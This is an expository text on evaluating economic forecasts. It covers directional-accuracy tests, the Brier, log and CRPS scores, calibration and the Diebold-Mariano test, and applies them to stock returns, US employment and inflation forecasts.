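The 1992 formula assumes the realised signs are independent from month to month if the forecasts have no skill. Monthly stock returns come close to this, but twelve-month returns measured every month don't. The return from January to January shares eleven of its twelve months with the return from February to February, so rises and falls come in long streaks. If the forecasts also come in streaks, they may match the returns for years by chance. 120 overlapping returns therefore provide far less evidence than 120 separate ones.

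Pesaran and Timmermann simulated unrelated series and counted how often the test falsely detected a connection. A test at the 5% level should do so in 5% of samples. With 100 observations and two categories, the original test did so in 10.3% of samples when each value of the series carried over half of the previous one, and in 23.5% when it carried over 0.8 of it. With 1,000 observations, the rate in the 0.8 case was still 24.6%.

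Their remedy, published in a journal in 2009, is to regress the realised sign on the forecast sign and on the previous months' realised and forecast signs, then test whether the current forecast still adds anything. In the same simulation, this regression test rejected in 5.8% of samples. However, it makes real skill harder to detect. When the shocks to the two series had a correlation of 0.2 and the carry-over was 0.8, it detected the connection in only 13.5% of samples of 100 observations and 74% of samples of 1,000.

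The correction also changed the results for real forecasts. Pesaran and Timmermann tested whether professional forecasters picked the right range for US economic growth between 1992 and 2005. For growth in the current year, they found strong evidence of skill with the original test. Most of that evidence disappeared after the correction, and it remained clear only when they divided growth into four ranges. They found no convincing evidence of skill a year ahead with either version of the test.

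The choice of method for small samples is still open. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, confirm that the standard tests reject too often and propose a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how large the test statistic can get by chance. Bürgi (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts*, proposes another test for short, serially dependent samples. In simulations, it balances false alarms against missed skill better than existing tests do.

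### The size of the move

Every test so far gives a month in which the market moves by 0.1% the same weight as a month in which it moves by 10%, so following a forecaster with a low success ratio can still make a profit. In the ten months of invented prices in the first section, forecaster A had a success ratio of only 0.4, but someone who bought one unit whenever A predicted a rise, and sold one short whenever A predicted a fall, would have gained 4. A's four correct calls came in months when the price moved by a total of 13, and the six wrong ones in months when it moved by a total of 9. Following B would have gained 16. Holding the asset would have gained 10, so A's profit is no sign of skill.

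Anatolyev and Gerko built this comparison into a test in 2005, which R Documentation's *Directional Accuracy Tests* lists beside the Pesaran-Timmermann test. It compares the average profit from following the calls with what the same mix of "up" and "down" calls would earn if timed at random. A called "up" eight times and "down" twice, so A's net position averaged 0.6 units. The price rose by an average of 1 a month, so random timing would have earned A 0.6 a month. A earned 0.4, which is 0.2 less. B's net position averaged 0.2 units, so random timing would have earned 0.2 a month. B earned 1.6, which is 1.4 more.

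*On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (2011) likewise argues that a success measure should account for the size of the realised move as well as its sign. *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) finds that exchange-rate forecasts from the ifo Institute's World Economic Survey perform better when the score counts the return instead of just the direction.

Bürgi's 2025 paper adds a test for users who lose most when a forecaster gets extreme events wrong. Using the new tests, Bürgi found that the same survey's forecasts of the euro against the dollar had predictive accuracy and made profits in some cases, but did not beat a simple time-series model. For the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the forecasts had value up to two quarters ahead. Extreme values were not the main reason, which is reassuring because a record that rests on two or three extreme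 quarters could easily be luck.

### The probability behind the call

A bare call of "up" could mean a 51% chance or a 99% chance. If the forecaster states the probability, the Brier score can take it into account. With p the stated probability of a rise, and y equal to 1 if the price rises and 0 if it falls, the score for one month is

Brier = (p − y)²

Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of a rise is q, the expected score splits in two, just as squared error did for the mean:

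E[(p − y)²] = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second part is zero when p = q, so reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

If two forecasters of the monthly index return, for which q is 54.4%, both call "up" every month, they have the same success ratio even if one gives a probability of 55% and the other 95%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.248 and 0.413, so the overconfident forecaster does much worse than one who says 50% every month.

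Unlike the success ratio, the Brier score rewards knowledge of volatility, but only slightly. If half of all months are calm and half turbulent, a forecaster who always gives the average probability of 54.6% has an expected score of 0.2479. A forecaster who knows which kind of month it is, and gives 56.6% in calm months and 52.5% in turbulent ones, has an expected score of 0.2475. It would take roughly 9,000 months of data for that difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Christoffersen and Diebold's mechanism can therefore be real and still be almost undetectable in a test on one monthly series.

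Whether knowing the volatility matters in practice depends on the decision. Suppose a fund would lose a fixed sum if the market fell next month, and can insure against this for 45% of the sum. It should buy the insurance whenever the chance of a fall is above 45%. That chance is 43% in calm months and 48% in turbulent ones, so the fund should insure only in turbulent months, even though the sign forecast is "up" in both. If the insurance cost 30% of the sum, the fund should always buy it, and knowing the volatility wouldn't change the decision.

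*Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* uses decisions of this kind, with two possible outcomes and two possible actions, to connect forecast scores with economic value. It discusses the Kuipers score, which is the share of rises that the forecaster rightly called "up" minus the share of falls wrongly called "up". In the ten-year record above, this is 57/72 − 33/48 = 0.10. "Always up" gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the score doesn't reward a forecaster just because rises are more common. The score is also closely related to the Pesaran-Timmermann test, because multiplying the score by 2y(1 − y) gives P − P*, the forecaster's lead of 0.05.

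### When the likelier sign loses money

For a normal distribution, the mean and the median are equal, so the sign of the expected return is also the more likely sign. When returns are skewed, the two signs can differ. Suppose a strategy gains 2% in 85% of months and loses 13% in the other 15%. The expected monthly return is 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 13 = −0.25%, so an investor who acts on a forecast of "up" every month loses money on average, even though the forecast has a success ratio of 85%.

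The skew can also run the other way, as in the first section's example density. This happens with very volatile shares, whose price can more than double but can't fall by more than 100%. Suppose the logarithm of a share price changes by an average of −0.003 a month, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The chance of a rise is Φ(−0.03) = 48.8%, but the expected return, using the previous section's formula for converting a log forecast into a mean price, is exp(−0.003 + 0.10²/2) − 1 = +0.2%. Over twelve months, the chance of a rise falls to 45.9% while the expected return grows to 2.4%.

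A forecaster who wants the best success ratio should therefore take the sign from the median, because "up" is the better call exactly when the chance of a rise is above one half. An investor who cares only about average profit should take it from the mean. Studies that turn point forecasts into sign forecasts don't always say which they used. The carbon study uses the mean, which can lower the success ratio of a good density forecast. The two rules agree for the monthly index in this section. For most series, the mean and the median are on opposite sides of the current price only when both are close to it or the distribution is very lopsided.

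### Do better scores mean better profits?

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often appears to do about as well on measures such as RMSFE and mean absolute error. Using interest-rate forecasts, they calculated what a user could have earned by acting on each one and found that these profits were only very weakly related to the error measures. Profits followed directional accuracy more closely, as noted in the first section, which would explain why firms keep paying. This fits the example of A and B, where the forecaster with the larger errors earned four times as much.

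It also seems to hold outside interest rates. *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) applied model-based forecasts to 45 currency pairs and found that profits were more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the forecast errors. According to the study, a correct call is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. One reason is the difference in interest rates between the two currencies. A trader who borrows at 5% a year to buy a currency that pays 2% loses about 0.25% a month in interest, so if the currency rises by only 0.1% in a month, the call is right but the trade loses money.

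These studies calculate the profit from trading mechanically on each forecast, so some link between direction and profit is built in. The M6 competition tested what happens when people make the forecasts and the investments separately. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes how teams made live submissions on 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds for twelve consecutive four-week periods from March 2022. For each asset, a team gave the probability that its return would fall in the lowest fifth of the hundred, the next fifth, and so on, and chose how much to invest in it, with short positions allowed.

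The organisers scored the probabilities with the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories. It adds up the forecast probabilities from the lowest category to the highest, does the same for the outcome, and averages the squared gaps between the two running totals. A team that was certain an asset would finish in the top fifth scored 0 if it did, 0.2 if it finished one category lower and 0.8 if it finished last. The benchmark gave every category 20%, which always averages 0.16. The organisers scored investments by dividing the portfolio's return by the standard deviation of its daily returns, and the benchmark portfolio held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

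Across the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts instead of copying the benchmark, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04. Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 among the best fifth of teams by combined rank, but the combined rank includes both scores, and the correlation fell to 0.12 among the top 5%. The most successful investors didn't put more money into the assets they forecast best.

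This is weaker evidence against forecasting than it may look. The teams predicted how assets would rank against each other, not whether they would rise, so M6 provides little evidence about sign forecasts. Teams didn't have to invest in line with their forecasts, and many didn't. Of the 163 teams in the overall ranking, 39 submitted once at the start and never updated. There was also little forecasting skill to turn into profit, since the teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the forecasting benchmark by at most 2.2%. Even the 38 teams that forecast better than the benchmark were overconfident, as outcomes they gave a probability well above 30% happened less often than they predicted.

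The logic of the Pesaran-Timmermann test gives a quick check on the whole competition. Of the 163 teams, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark and 47 beat the investment benchmark. Eleven teams beat both, which is about the number expected if the two results were independent (163 × (38/163) × (47/163) ≈ 11).

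## US employment growth up to April 2020: what the log score and the CRPS reward

The Brier score evaluates one stated probability, such as the chance of a rise, while a score for a density forecast compares a whole distribution with the single number that occurs. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions*, Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2023) score density forecasts of monthly US employment growth from thirteen models. Their data run from January 1980 to April 2020, so the last month they score is when employment collapsed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

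All thirteen models predict growth from its own past. Six are ordinary autoregressions that use either the last month or the last twelve months. Six more let the coefficients drift over time and use one or two months. Within each group, some models assume that the typical size of shocks is constant, while others let it vary over time (stochastic volatility), with either normal shocks or shocks from a Student-t distribution, which makes extreme values more likely. The last model switches between a calm and a volatile state. Each model is fitted on a rolling window of 240 months and forecasts growth one and twelve months ahead, which leaves about twenty years of monthly forecasts to score.

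### Two ways to score a density

If f is the forecast density and y the outcome, the log score is

log score = −log f(y)

The log score is infinite if a forecaster put no density at the value that occurred, and the more density the forecaster put there, the lower (better) the score.

The CRPS uses the cumulative distribution F(z), the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower. Once the outcome is known, the "right" probability is 0 for every z below y and 1 for every z from y upwards. The CRPS squares the gap at each z and adds up the results:

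CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Here 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Each squared gap is a Brier score for the event "the outcome is z or lower", so the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores over all possible thresholds.

Suppose employment grows by 0.2% in a month. Forecaster E gave 20% to that value and 40% each to 0.1% and 0.3%. Forecaster F also gave it 20%, but gave 40% each to −0.2% and 0.6%. With probabilities in place of densities, both have a log score of −log 0.2 = 1.61. For E, the cumulative probability is 0.4 between 0.1 and 0.2, where it should be 0, and 0.6 between 0.2 and 0.3, where it should be 1. E's CRPS is therefore 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.032. F's cumulative probabilities are off by the same amounts over intervals four times as long, so F's CRPS is 0.128. E does better on the CRPS because it put its remaining 80% closer to the outcome, which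 makes no difference to the log score.

*Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) describes the log score as local, because it evaluates the distribution at one point, and the CRPS as global, because it evaluates the whole distribution. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the log score is the only differentiable proper score that depends solely on the density at the outcome.

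The CRPS can also be written as a difference between two average distances, as in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, and the second subtracts half the average distance between two draws. This form makes the CRPS easy to compute for the employment models, whose densities consist of simulated draws. For a point forecast x, every draw equals x, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, |x − y|.

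For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ. The average distance to the outcome is σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z)], where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Two independent draws are 2σ/√π apart on average. Therefore

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

The log score of the same forecast is ½ log(2π) + log σ + z²/2. When the outcome is far from the mean, the log score grows with the square of the forecast error, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to the error.

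### How the employment models ranked

The table gives each model's rank among the thirteen by average CRPS, first at one month and then at twelve. Iacopini and colleagues do not report log scores.

| Model | Constant volatility | Stochastic volatility, normal shocks | Stochastic volatility, Student-t shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, 1 month | 13 / 12 | 10 / 4 | 9 / 3 |
| Autoregression, 12 months | 11 / 13 | 8 / 1 | 7 / 2 |
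| Drifting coefficients, 1 month | 4 / 5 | 6 / 7 | 5 / 8 |
| Drifting coefficients, 2 months | 1 / 6 | 2 / 9 | 3 / 10 |

The switching model came 12th and 11th. At one month, the six models with drifting coefficients took the first six places, and stochastic volatility didn't improve them. At twelve months, ordinary autoregressions with stochastic volatility did best. The twelve-month autoregression went from last place to first when its volatility could drift. At both horizons, every model except the constant-volatility version of that autoregression was significantly better than the simplest one, by the kind of test the next section explains.

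These rankings are averages over a period in which the best model changed often. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020), counts how often each model was best. The model ranked first overall at the one-month horizon was best only 10% of the time, and no model was best more than 17% of the time at either horizon.

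A CRPS ranking can't be used to tell whether a model scored better because its forecasts were better centred or because their widths were more realistic. If a normal forecast with standard deviation σ is correct, its expected CRPS is σ/√π, or about 0.564σ, and its RMSFE is σ. If a better predictor lowers σ by 10% and the forecaster narrows the density to match, RMSFE, expected absolute error and CRPS all fall by exactly 10%. These gains are the same improvement, even when a paper reports them in three columns.

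The CRPS adds information beyond the point and sign scores when the width of the forecast distribution changes separately from its centre. In the previous section's example, monthly returns had a standard deviation of 3% in calm months and 8% in turbulent ones. A forecaster who knows which kind of month is coming has an average CRPS of 3.10. A forecaster who always uses a normal distribution with the overall standard deviation of 6.04% has an average CRPS of 3.28, which is about 6% higher, and a log score that is worse by 0.21. Both make the same point and sign forecasts. Knowledge of volatility is therefore fairly easy to see in a density score, though it hardly affects the Brier score for the sign.

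### Half the true width, or double

Both scores are proper. If the outcome really follows a distribution G, then no other forecast F has a better expected score:

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)], where Y follows G

The expected scores of the forecast density f and the true density g differ by ∫ g log(g/f) for the log score and by ∫ (F − G)² for the CRPS, where F and G are the corresponding distribution functions. Neither difference can be negative, and each is zero only when the forecast is correct.

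Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) note in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that rewarding forecasters with the density f(y) itself, instead of its logarithm, is improper. If the true distribution is a standard normal, N(0,1), a forecaster who reports it expects a reward of 0.282. One who reports half the true standard deviation expects 0.357, and the expected reward rises towards 0.399 as the reported standard deviation approaches zero.

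Propriety guarantees that the correct distribution wins, but it doesn't determine which of two wrong ones scores better. Real forecasts are nearly always somewhat wrong, so this matters in practice. Suppose again that the truth is N(0,1). All forecasters get the mean right, but a "narrow" forecaster states a standard deviation of 0.5 and a "wide" one states 2. The expected log score of a normal forecast with standard deviation σ is

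0.919 + log σ + 1/(2σ²)

and its expected CRPS is

[√2 × √(1 + σ²) − σ] / √π

| | Correct (σ = 1) | Narrow (σ = 0.5) | Wide (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log score | 1.42 | 2.23 (worse by 0.81) | 1.74 (worse by 0.32) |
| Expected CRPS | 0.564 | 0.610 (8% worse) | 0.656 (16% worse) |
| RMSFE | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wide forecaster does better than the narrow one on the log score but worse on the CRPS. All three forecasters report the same point forecast, so their RMSFEs are equal. They also make the same sign call whatever the current value is.

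The log score penalizes narrowness so heavily because the narrow density is almost zero at outcomes that aren't very unusual. An outcome of 2 has a log score of 8.2 under the narrow forecast and 2.1 under the wide one. A forecaster would have to overstate the standard deviation by a factor of 3.55 to do as badly as the narrow forecaster on the log score, but only by a factor of 1.66 to do as badly on the CRPS.

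The CRPS penalty for doubling the scale is exactly twice the penalty for halving it. Buchweitz and colleagues explain that the gap ∫ (F − G)² stays the same if F and G change places, so forecasting a scale of 2 when the truth is 1 is as bad as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. The second forecast halves the true scale, but in units twice as large, which doubles the penalty. The argument works for any shape of distribution, so the CRPS always penalises multiplying the scale by some factor more than dividing it by the same factor. The log score has the opposite tendency for normal, exponential and several other families, though not for all.

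The same pattern appears in real forecasts. Among ten leading forecasters of US COVID-19 deaths, one ranked sixth on the log score and second on the CRPS, while another ranked fourth on the log score and eighth on the CRPS. Among these forecasters and in a retail forecasting competition, those with unusually wide densities generally did at least as well on the log score as on the CRPS.

This also affects what forecasters should report if they aren't sure of the width. Suppose someone has to submit a normal distribution centred on the right value and thinks the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The best width to state is 1.46 under the log score and 1.15 under the CRPS. (If the rules allowed it, an equal mixture of the two distributions would be the best forecast under both.)

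The penalties above are differences for the log score and percentages for the CRPS because the two scores respond differently to a change of units. The CRPS is in the units of the series, so the ratio of two CRPSs is the same whether growth is in percent or basis points. Changing the units adds the same constant to every log score, which doesn't change the differences between scores but can turn a 5% improvement in the log score into a 50% one.

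### What one extreme month does

Here are the scores of the same three forecasters for particular outcomes.

| Outcome | Log score: correct | Log score: narrow | Log score: wide | CRPS: correct | CRPS: narrow | CRPS: wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 18.2 | 2.7 | 2.44 | 2.72 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 200.2 | 14.1 | 9.44 | 9.72 | 8.87 |

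The last row is a shock of ten standard deviations, which nobody would expect from the ordinary months. In that month, the wide forecaster's log score is 36.8 better than the score of the forecaster whose distribution was right for every other month. The wide forecaster normally loses 0.32 a month, so the shock makes up for 116 ordinary months. On the CRPS, the wide forecaster gains 0.56 from the shock and normally loses 0.09 a month, so the shock makes up for only six.

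Iacopini and colleagues don't give rankings that exclude the pandemic months. The arithmetic suggests that April 2020 raised every model's average CRPS by a similar amount and probably didn't change the one-month ranking much. With log scores, that one month might have decided the ranking.

*Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar, 2025) reports a similar result with quarterly data. For US output, its preferred model had a cumulative log-score advantage of 9.8 over a restricted version during the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s. During the pandemic, the advantage was 1,108, or 222 a quarter. Taken literally, this means that the preferred model's density at the outcome was typically about 10⁹⁶ times the restricted model's. Yet over the whole evaluation period, the two models' RMSFEs for output were within 2% of each other at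 every horizon.

Such numbers can also be partly computational noise. When a density comes from simulation, its height far out in the tail depends on a few extreme draws. The resulting error makes the log score worse on average, even if the density estimates are right on average. Suppose two runs put the density at the outcome at 0.001 and 0.003, and the true value is 0.002. The two log scores average 6.36 instead of the correct 6.21, because the low estimate raises the score by more than the high one lowers it.

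In *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, Gustafsson and Villani (2026) used log scores on quarterly US data to choose a setting that controls how strongly a model pulls its coefficients towards standard values. Five runs of the same procedure gave 0.40, 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45. Much of the instability came from the third quarter of 1980, when interest rates fell unexpectedly during the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation. Even with 20,000 draws, that one quarter could move the total log score by four or five points, enough to count as strong evidence for the wrong model. A different method, which subtracts the log likelihood of the training data from that of the full data, gave 0.50 once and 0.55 four times.

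### Calibration

The scores compare forecasters with each other. A forecaster is calibrated if their probabilities match how often things happen. For a density forecast, this means outcomes fall below its 10% point in 10% of months, below its 50% point in half of them, and so on.

The usual check uses the probability integral transform, or PIT. This is the forecast's cumulative distribution evaluated at the outcome, F(y). If a forecaster gave a 30% probability to growth of 0.1% or less, and growth was 0.1%, the PIT is 0.30. Over many months, the PITs of a calibrated forecaster are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, sort them into five equal bins, each of which should hold 20%. For the forecasters in the last example, the long-run shares are:

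| PIT | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Narrow | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% |
| Wide | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% |

Too many outcomes fall in the tails of the narrow forecaster's densities, so too many PITs land in the outer bins of the histogram. The wide forecaster's PITs are concentrated in the middle bins. A forecaster whose densities are centred too high would have too many PITs near 0.

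With 240 independent months, a bin's share would fall between about 15% and 25% by chance in 95% of cases, so both mistakes would be obvious. Twelve-month forecasts aren't independent, because they overlap like the twelve-month returns in the previous section. Rossi and Sekhposyan describe one remedy, which is to split the PITs into groups in which they are at least h months apart. For twelve-month forecasts, this leaves twelve groups of about 20, and that range widens to between 2% and 38% in each group, so even the narrow forecaster could pass.

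Iacopini and colleagues apply a calibration test designed for forecasts several months ahead. Only one of the 26 combinations of model and horizon fails at the 5% level, with a p-value of 4.9%. About one failure would be expected by chance even if every model were calibrated. April 2020 hardly affects this result. Any model that gave the collapse almost no probability gets a PIT near zero for that month, whether the probability was one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and this is only one of some 240 values.

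A forecast can pass the test without being useful. The constant-volatility autoregression on twelve months had the highest p-value at both horizons but came 11th and 13th on the CRPS. A forecaster who issued the long-run distribution of growth every month would also have evenly spread PITs while ignoring all recent news. (Their PITs would come in runs, though, which a test for independence could detect.) The aim is therefore to make densities as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated, and a proper score measures both.

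### Weights for the centre or the tails

The CRPS is also a sum of scores for quantiles, as *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) points out. If q(α) is the value that the forecaster expects the outcome to stay below with probability α, then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ 2 [1{y ≤ q(α)} − α] [q(α) − y] dα

Suppose the forecaster's 10% quantile for employment growth is −0.1%. If growth is 0.2%, the penalty at this level is 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06. If growth is −0.4%, the miss is the same size but the penalty is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.54, because the forecaster gave growth below −0.1% only a 10% chance. At the median, the penalty is the absolute error.

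A user who cares mainly about one part of the distribution can multiply each quantile's penalty by a weight. Iacopini and colleagues list α(1 − α) for the centre, (2α − 1)² for both tails, (1 − α)² for the left tail and α² for the right. The user can also weight the thresholds z in the original formula, for instance to emphasise growth below zero. The score remains proper with either kind of weight.

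| Expected penalty compared with the correct forecast | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, centre weights | 4% worse | 11% worse |
| CRPS, equal weights | 8% worse | 16% worse |
| CRPS, tail weights | 21% worse | 34% worse |

Tail weights increase the penalty for both mistakes, but the narrow forecaster still scores better. A tail-weighted CRPS may therefore disappoint someone who chooses it to punish overconfidence. It gives more weight to the outer quantiles, but still penalises misses there in proportion to their size.

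### A score for lopsided worries

Weights determine which values matter, but not whether it is worse to forecast too high or too low. A government that would start a stimulus programme if employment growth fell below some threshold may worry more about forecasts that are too optimistic. Iacopini and colleagues designed the asymmetric continuous probability score, or ACPS, for users like this.

The score has a setting c between 0 and 1. At each threshold u, let P be the forecast probability that the outcome will be u or lower. The forecaster earns

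- (c² − P²) / T if the outcome is above u
- [(1 − c)² − (1 − P)²] / T if the outcome is u or lower

where T is (1 − c)² if P is above c, and c² otherwise. The ACPS adds these up over all thresholds, and higher is better.

With c = 0.05, a forecaster who is certain and right about whether growth will be above a threshold u scores 1 at that threshold. One who is certain that growth will be above u scores −39 if it is below, and the opposite mistake scores −1.1. Setting c = 0.95 swaps the two penalties. With c = 0.5, the score at each threshold simplifies to 1 minus four times the squared difference used in the CRPS, so over a fixed range of thresholds the ACPS ranks forecasts exactly as the CRPS does. The employment rankings at c = 0.5 match the CRPS rankings at both horizons.

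The rankings change a lot at other settings of c. The model that won on the CRPS at one month, with drifting coefficients and constant volatility, falls to fourth at c = 0.05 and sixth at c = 0.95. The twelve-month autoregressions with stochastic volatility, which were seventh and eighth, take the top two places at both settings. The same models can lead at both because very low and very high settings each heavily penalize a forecast when an outcome it treated as almost impossible occurs, so they reward realistic tails as well as caution in one direction.

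At twelve months, the simplest autoregression with stochastic volatility and normal shocks ranks 12th at c = 0.05 and first at c = 0.95. But at c = 0.05, only the switching model, in ninth place, differs significantly from the benchmark, so the order of the others could easily be due to chance. April 2020 may be part of the reason, because at this setting each unit by which employment fell short of a confident forecast adds 39 to the penalty instead of 3, and a single very large penalty makes average differences very uncertain.

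The paper uses several values of c because it had no data on how lopsided real policymakers' preferences are. A user would have to choose one value before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could use the choice of c to decide which forecast wins.

### Why scoring only the extreme months goes wrong

After a crisis, people naturally ask who predicted it and compare forecasters only on the crisis months. Suppose the outcome is drawn from N(0,1) every month. An honest forecaster always forecasts N(0,1), while an alarmist always forecasts N(−2,1), a severe slump. An evaluator then compares them only on the worst 5% of months, when the outcome is below −1.645.

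| | Honest | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, all months | 1.42 | 3.42 |
| Log score, worst 5% of months | 3.12 | 0.99 |
| CRPS, all months | 0.56 | 1.54 |
| CRPS, worst 5% of months | 1.52 | 0.29 |

The alarmist wins easily on the selected months despite knowing nothing about when slumps will happen. Both scores are proper over all months but not over the selected ones, because the selection leaves out the alarmist's false alarms. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named the problem in their 2017 paper *Forecaster's dilemma*. Forecasters who know they will be judged only after disasters have to choose between honesty and a good score.

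Multiplying the log score by a weight that depends on the outcome has the same flaw, since scoring only the bad months means giving all others a weight of zero. Iacopini and colleagues note that a well-known weighted likelihood method is improper for this reason. Buchweitz and colleagues add that some weighted log scores remain proper but are less intuitive. The weighted CRPS avoids the problem because its weights apply to thresholds or quantiles, so every month counts. Even if the weights cover only thresholds below −1.645, the score still penalizes the alarmist in each ordinary month for giving those values a 64% probability.

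Leaving extreme months out causes the opposite problem. Gustafsson and Villani note that researchers quite often exclude periods such as the pandemic to keep them from dominating the comparison. If outcomes are N(0,1) and an evaluator drops every month more than two standard deviations from zero, the normal forecast with the best log score has a standard deviation of 0.88 instead of 1, so the exclusion rewards forecasters who understate the risk. Reporting results with and without the pandemic is safer, because readers can then see how much the pandemic affects them.

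### Log score or CRPS?

Gustafsson and Villani call the log score and related estimates the "de facto standard" for comparing Bayesian models. The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened, which some statisticians consider fairer than judging probabilities for events that never occurred. The risk of an infinite penalty can also be an advantage, because it makes forecasters think carefully about unlikely events. Critics reply that the choice between a probability of one in a million and one in a billion is often arbitrary, and that a score shouldn't depend so heavily on it.

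The CRPS is becoming more popular, according to *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior*. It gives credit for near misses, and a single extreme month affects it less than it affects the log score. Because it equals the absolute error for a point forecast, it also puts point and density forecasts on one scale. Buchweitz and colleagues attribute part of its popularity to convenience, since it can be computed from simulated draws without a density. However, it is lenient towards overconfidence, which matters to anyone who sets aside reserves against a bad month. For that user, a forecast with half the true standard deviation is dangerous, and a score that ranks it above a forecast that is too wide is hard to defend.

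*ScoringBench* (2026) recommends choosing the score and its weights according to which parts of the distribution matter for the decision. For a monthly series with a few violent shocks and no single user, it makes sense to report both the log score and the CRPS. If they rank two forecasters with similar point errors differently, one forecaster's distributions are probably too narrow or the other's too wide, and the PIT histograms will usually show which.

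## Monthly inflation: testing whether one forecast beats another

A forecaster can have the best score over ten years because of a few lucky months. Inflation is a good series for studying this problem because economists have long struggled to beat the no-change forecast. In 2001, Atkeson and Ohanian found that this forecast predicted US inflation at least as well as several models based on the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low. Two studies from 2026 test whether machine learning does any better.

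### Eight forecasts of US inflation

Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, forecast the twelve-month percentage change in US consumer prices. Their Phillips curve is a regression:

inflation in h months = α + β₁ × current inflation + β₂ × (unemployment − its average over the past five years)

It is compared with the no-change forecast, an autoregression on current inflation, a linear regression on nine predictors and four machine-learning methods. A random forest averages many decision trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees. Elastic net is a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero, and support vector regression fits a smooth curve while ignoring small errors.

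The researchers re-estimated every model each month on an expanding window. This gave 208 forecasts at three months, 206 at six and 204 at twelve, starting in 2007. They also did everything twice, once with the predictors as first published (real-time data) and once with the predictors as they stand today (revised data). Here are the RMSFEs in percentage points, real-time first:

| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
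|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 0.81 / 0.81 | 1.29 / 1.29 | 2.14 / 2.14 |
| Autoregression | 0.83 / 0.83 | 1.38 / 1.38 | 2.01 / 2.01 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.40 / 1.41 | 1.94 / 1.94 |
| Nine-predictor regression | 0.97 / 0.90 | 1.73 / 1.43 | 2.17 / 1.78 |
| Random forest | 0.92 / 0.90 | 1.28 / 1.31 | 1.91 / 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 1.30 / 1.45 |
| Elastic net | 0.91 / 0.85 | 1.49 / 1.39 | 2.00 / 1.77 |
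| Support vector regression | 1.12 / 1.05 | 1.42 / 1.35 | 1.68 / 1.67 |

No forecast beat the no-change forecast three months ahead. With real-time data, gradient boosting's errors were 35% smaller than the Phillips curve's at six months and 33% smaller at twelve. Both gaps are large, but we still need to test how easily chance could produce them.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed the test that most researchers now use. It starts with the difference between the two forecasts' scores in each month t. For squared errors, this is

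d(t) = e₁(t)² − e₂(t)²

A positive difference means that forecast 2 was better that month. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero, and the test divides the average difference by its standard error.

The standard error is the hard part. If the monthly differences were independent, it would be the square root of their variance divided by n, the number of months. Forecasts more than one month ahead overlap, though, as the twelve-month stock returns did. Three-month forecasts made in January and February both miss the news of March and April, while forecasts made three months apart have no missed news in common. In general, the errors of good h-month forecasts can be correlated up to h − 1 months apart, and the test allows for this with a long-run variance:

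long-run variance = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₍h−1₎)

DM = average difference / √(long-run variance / n)

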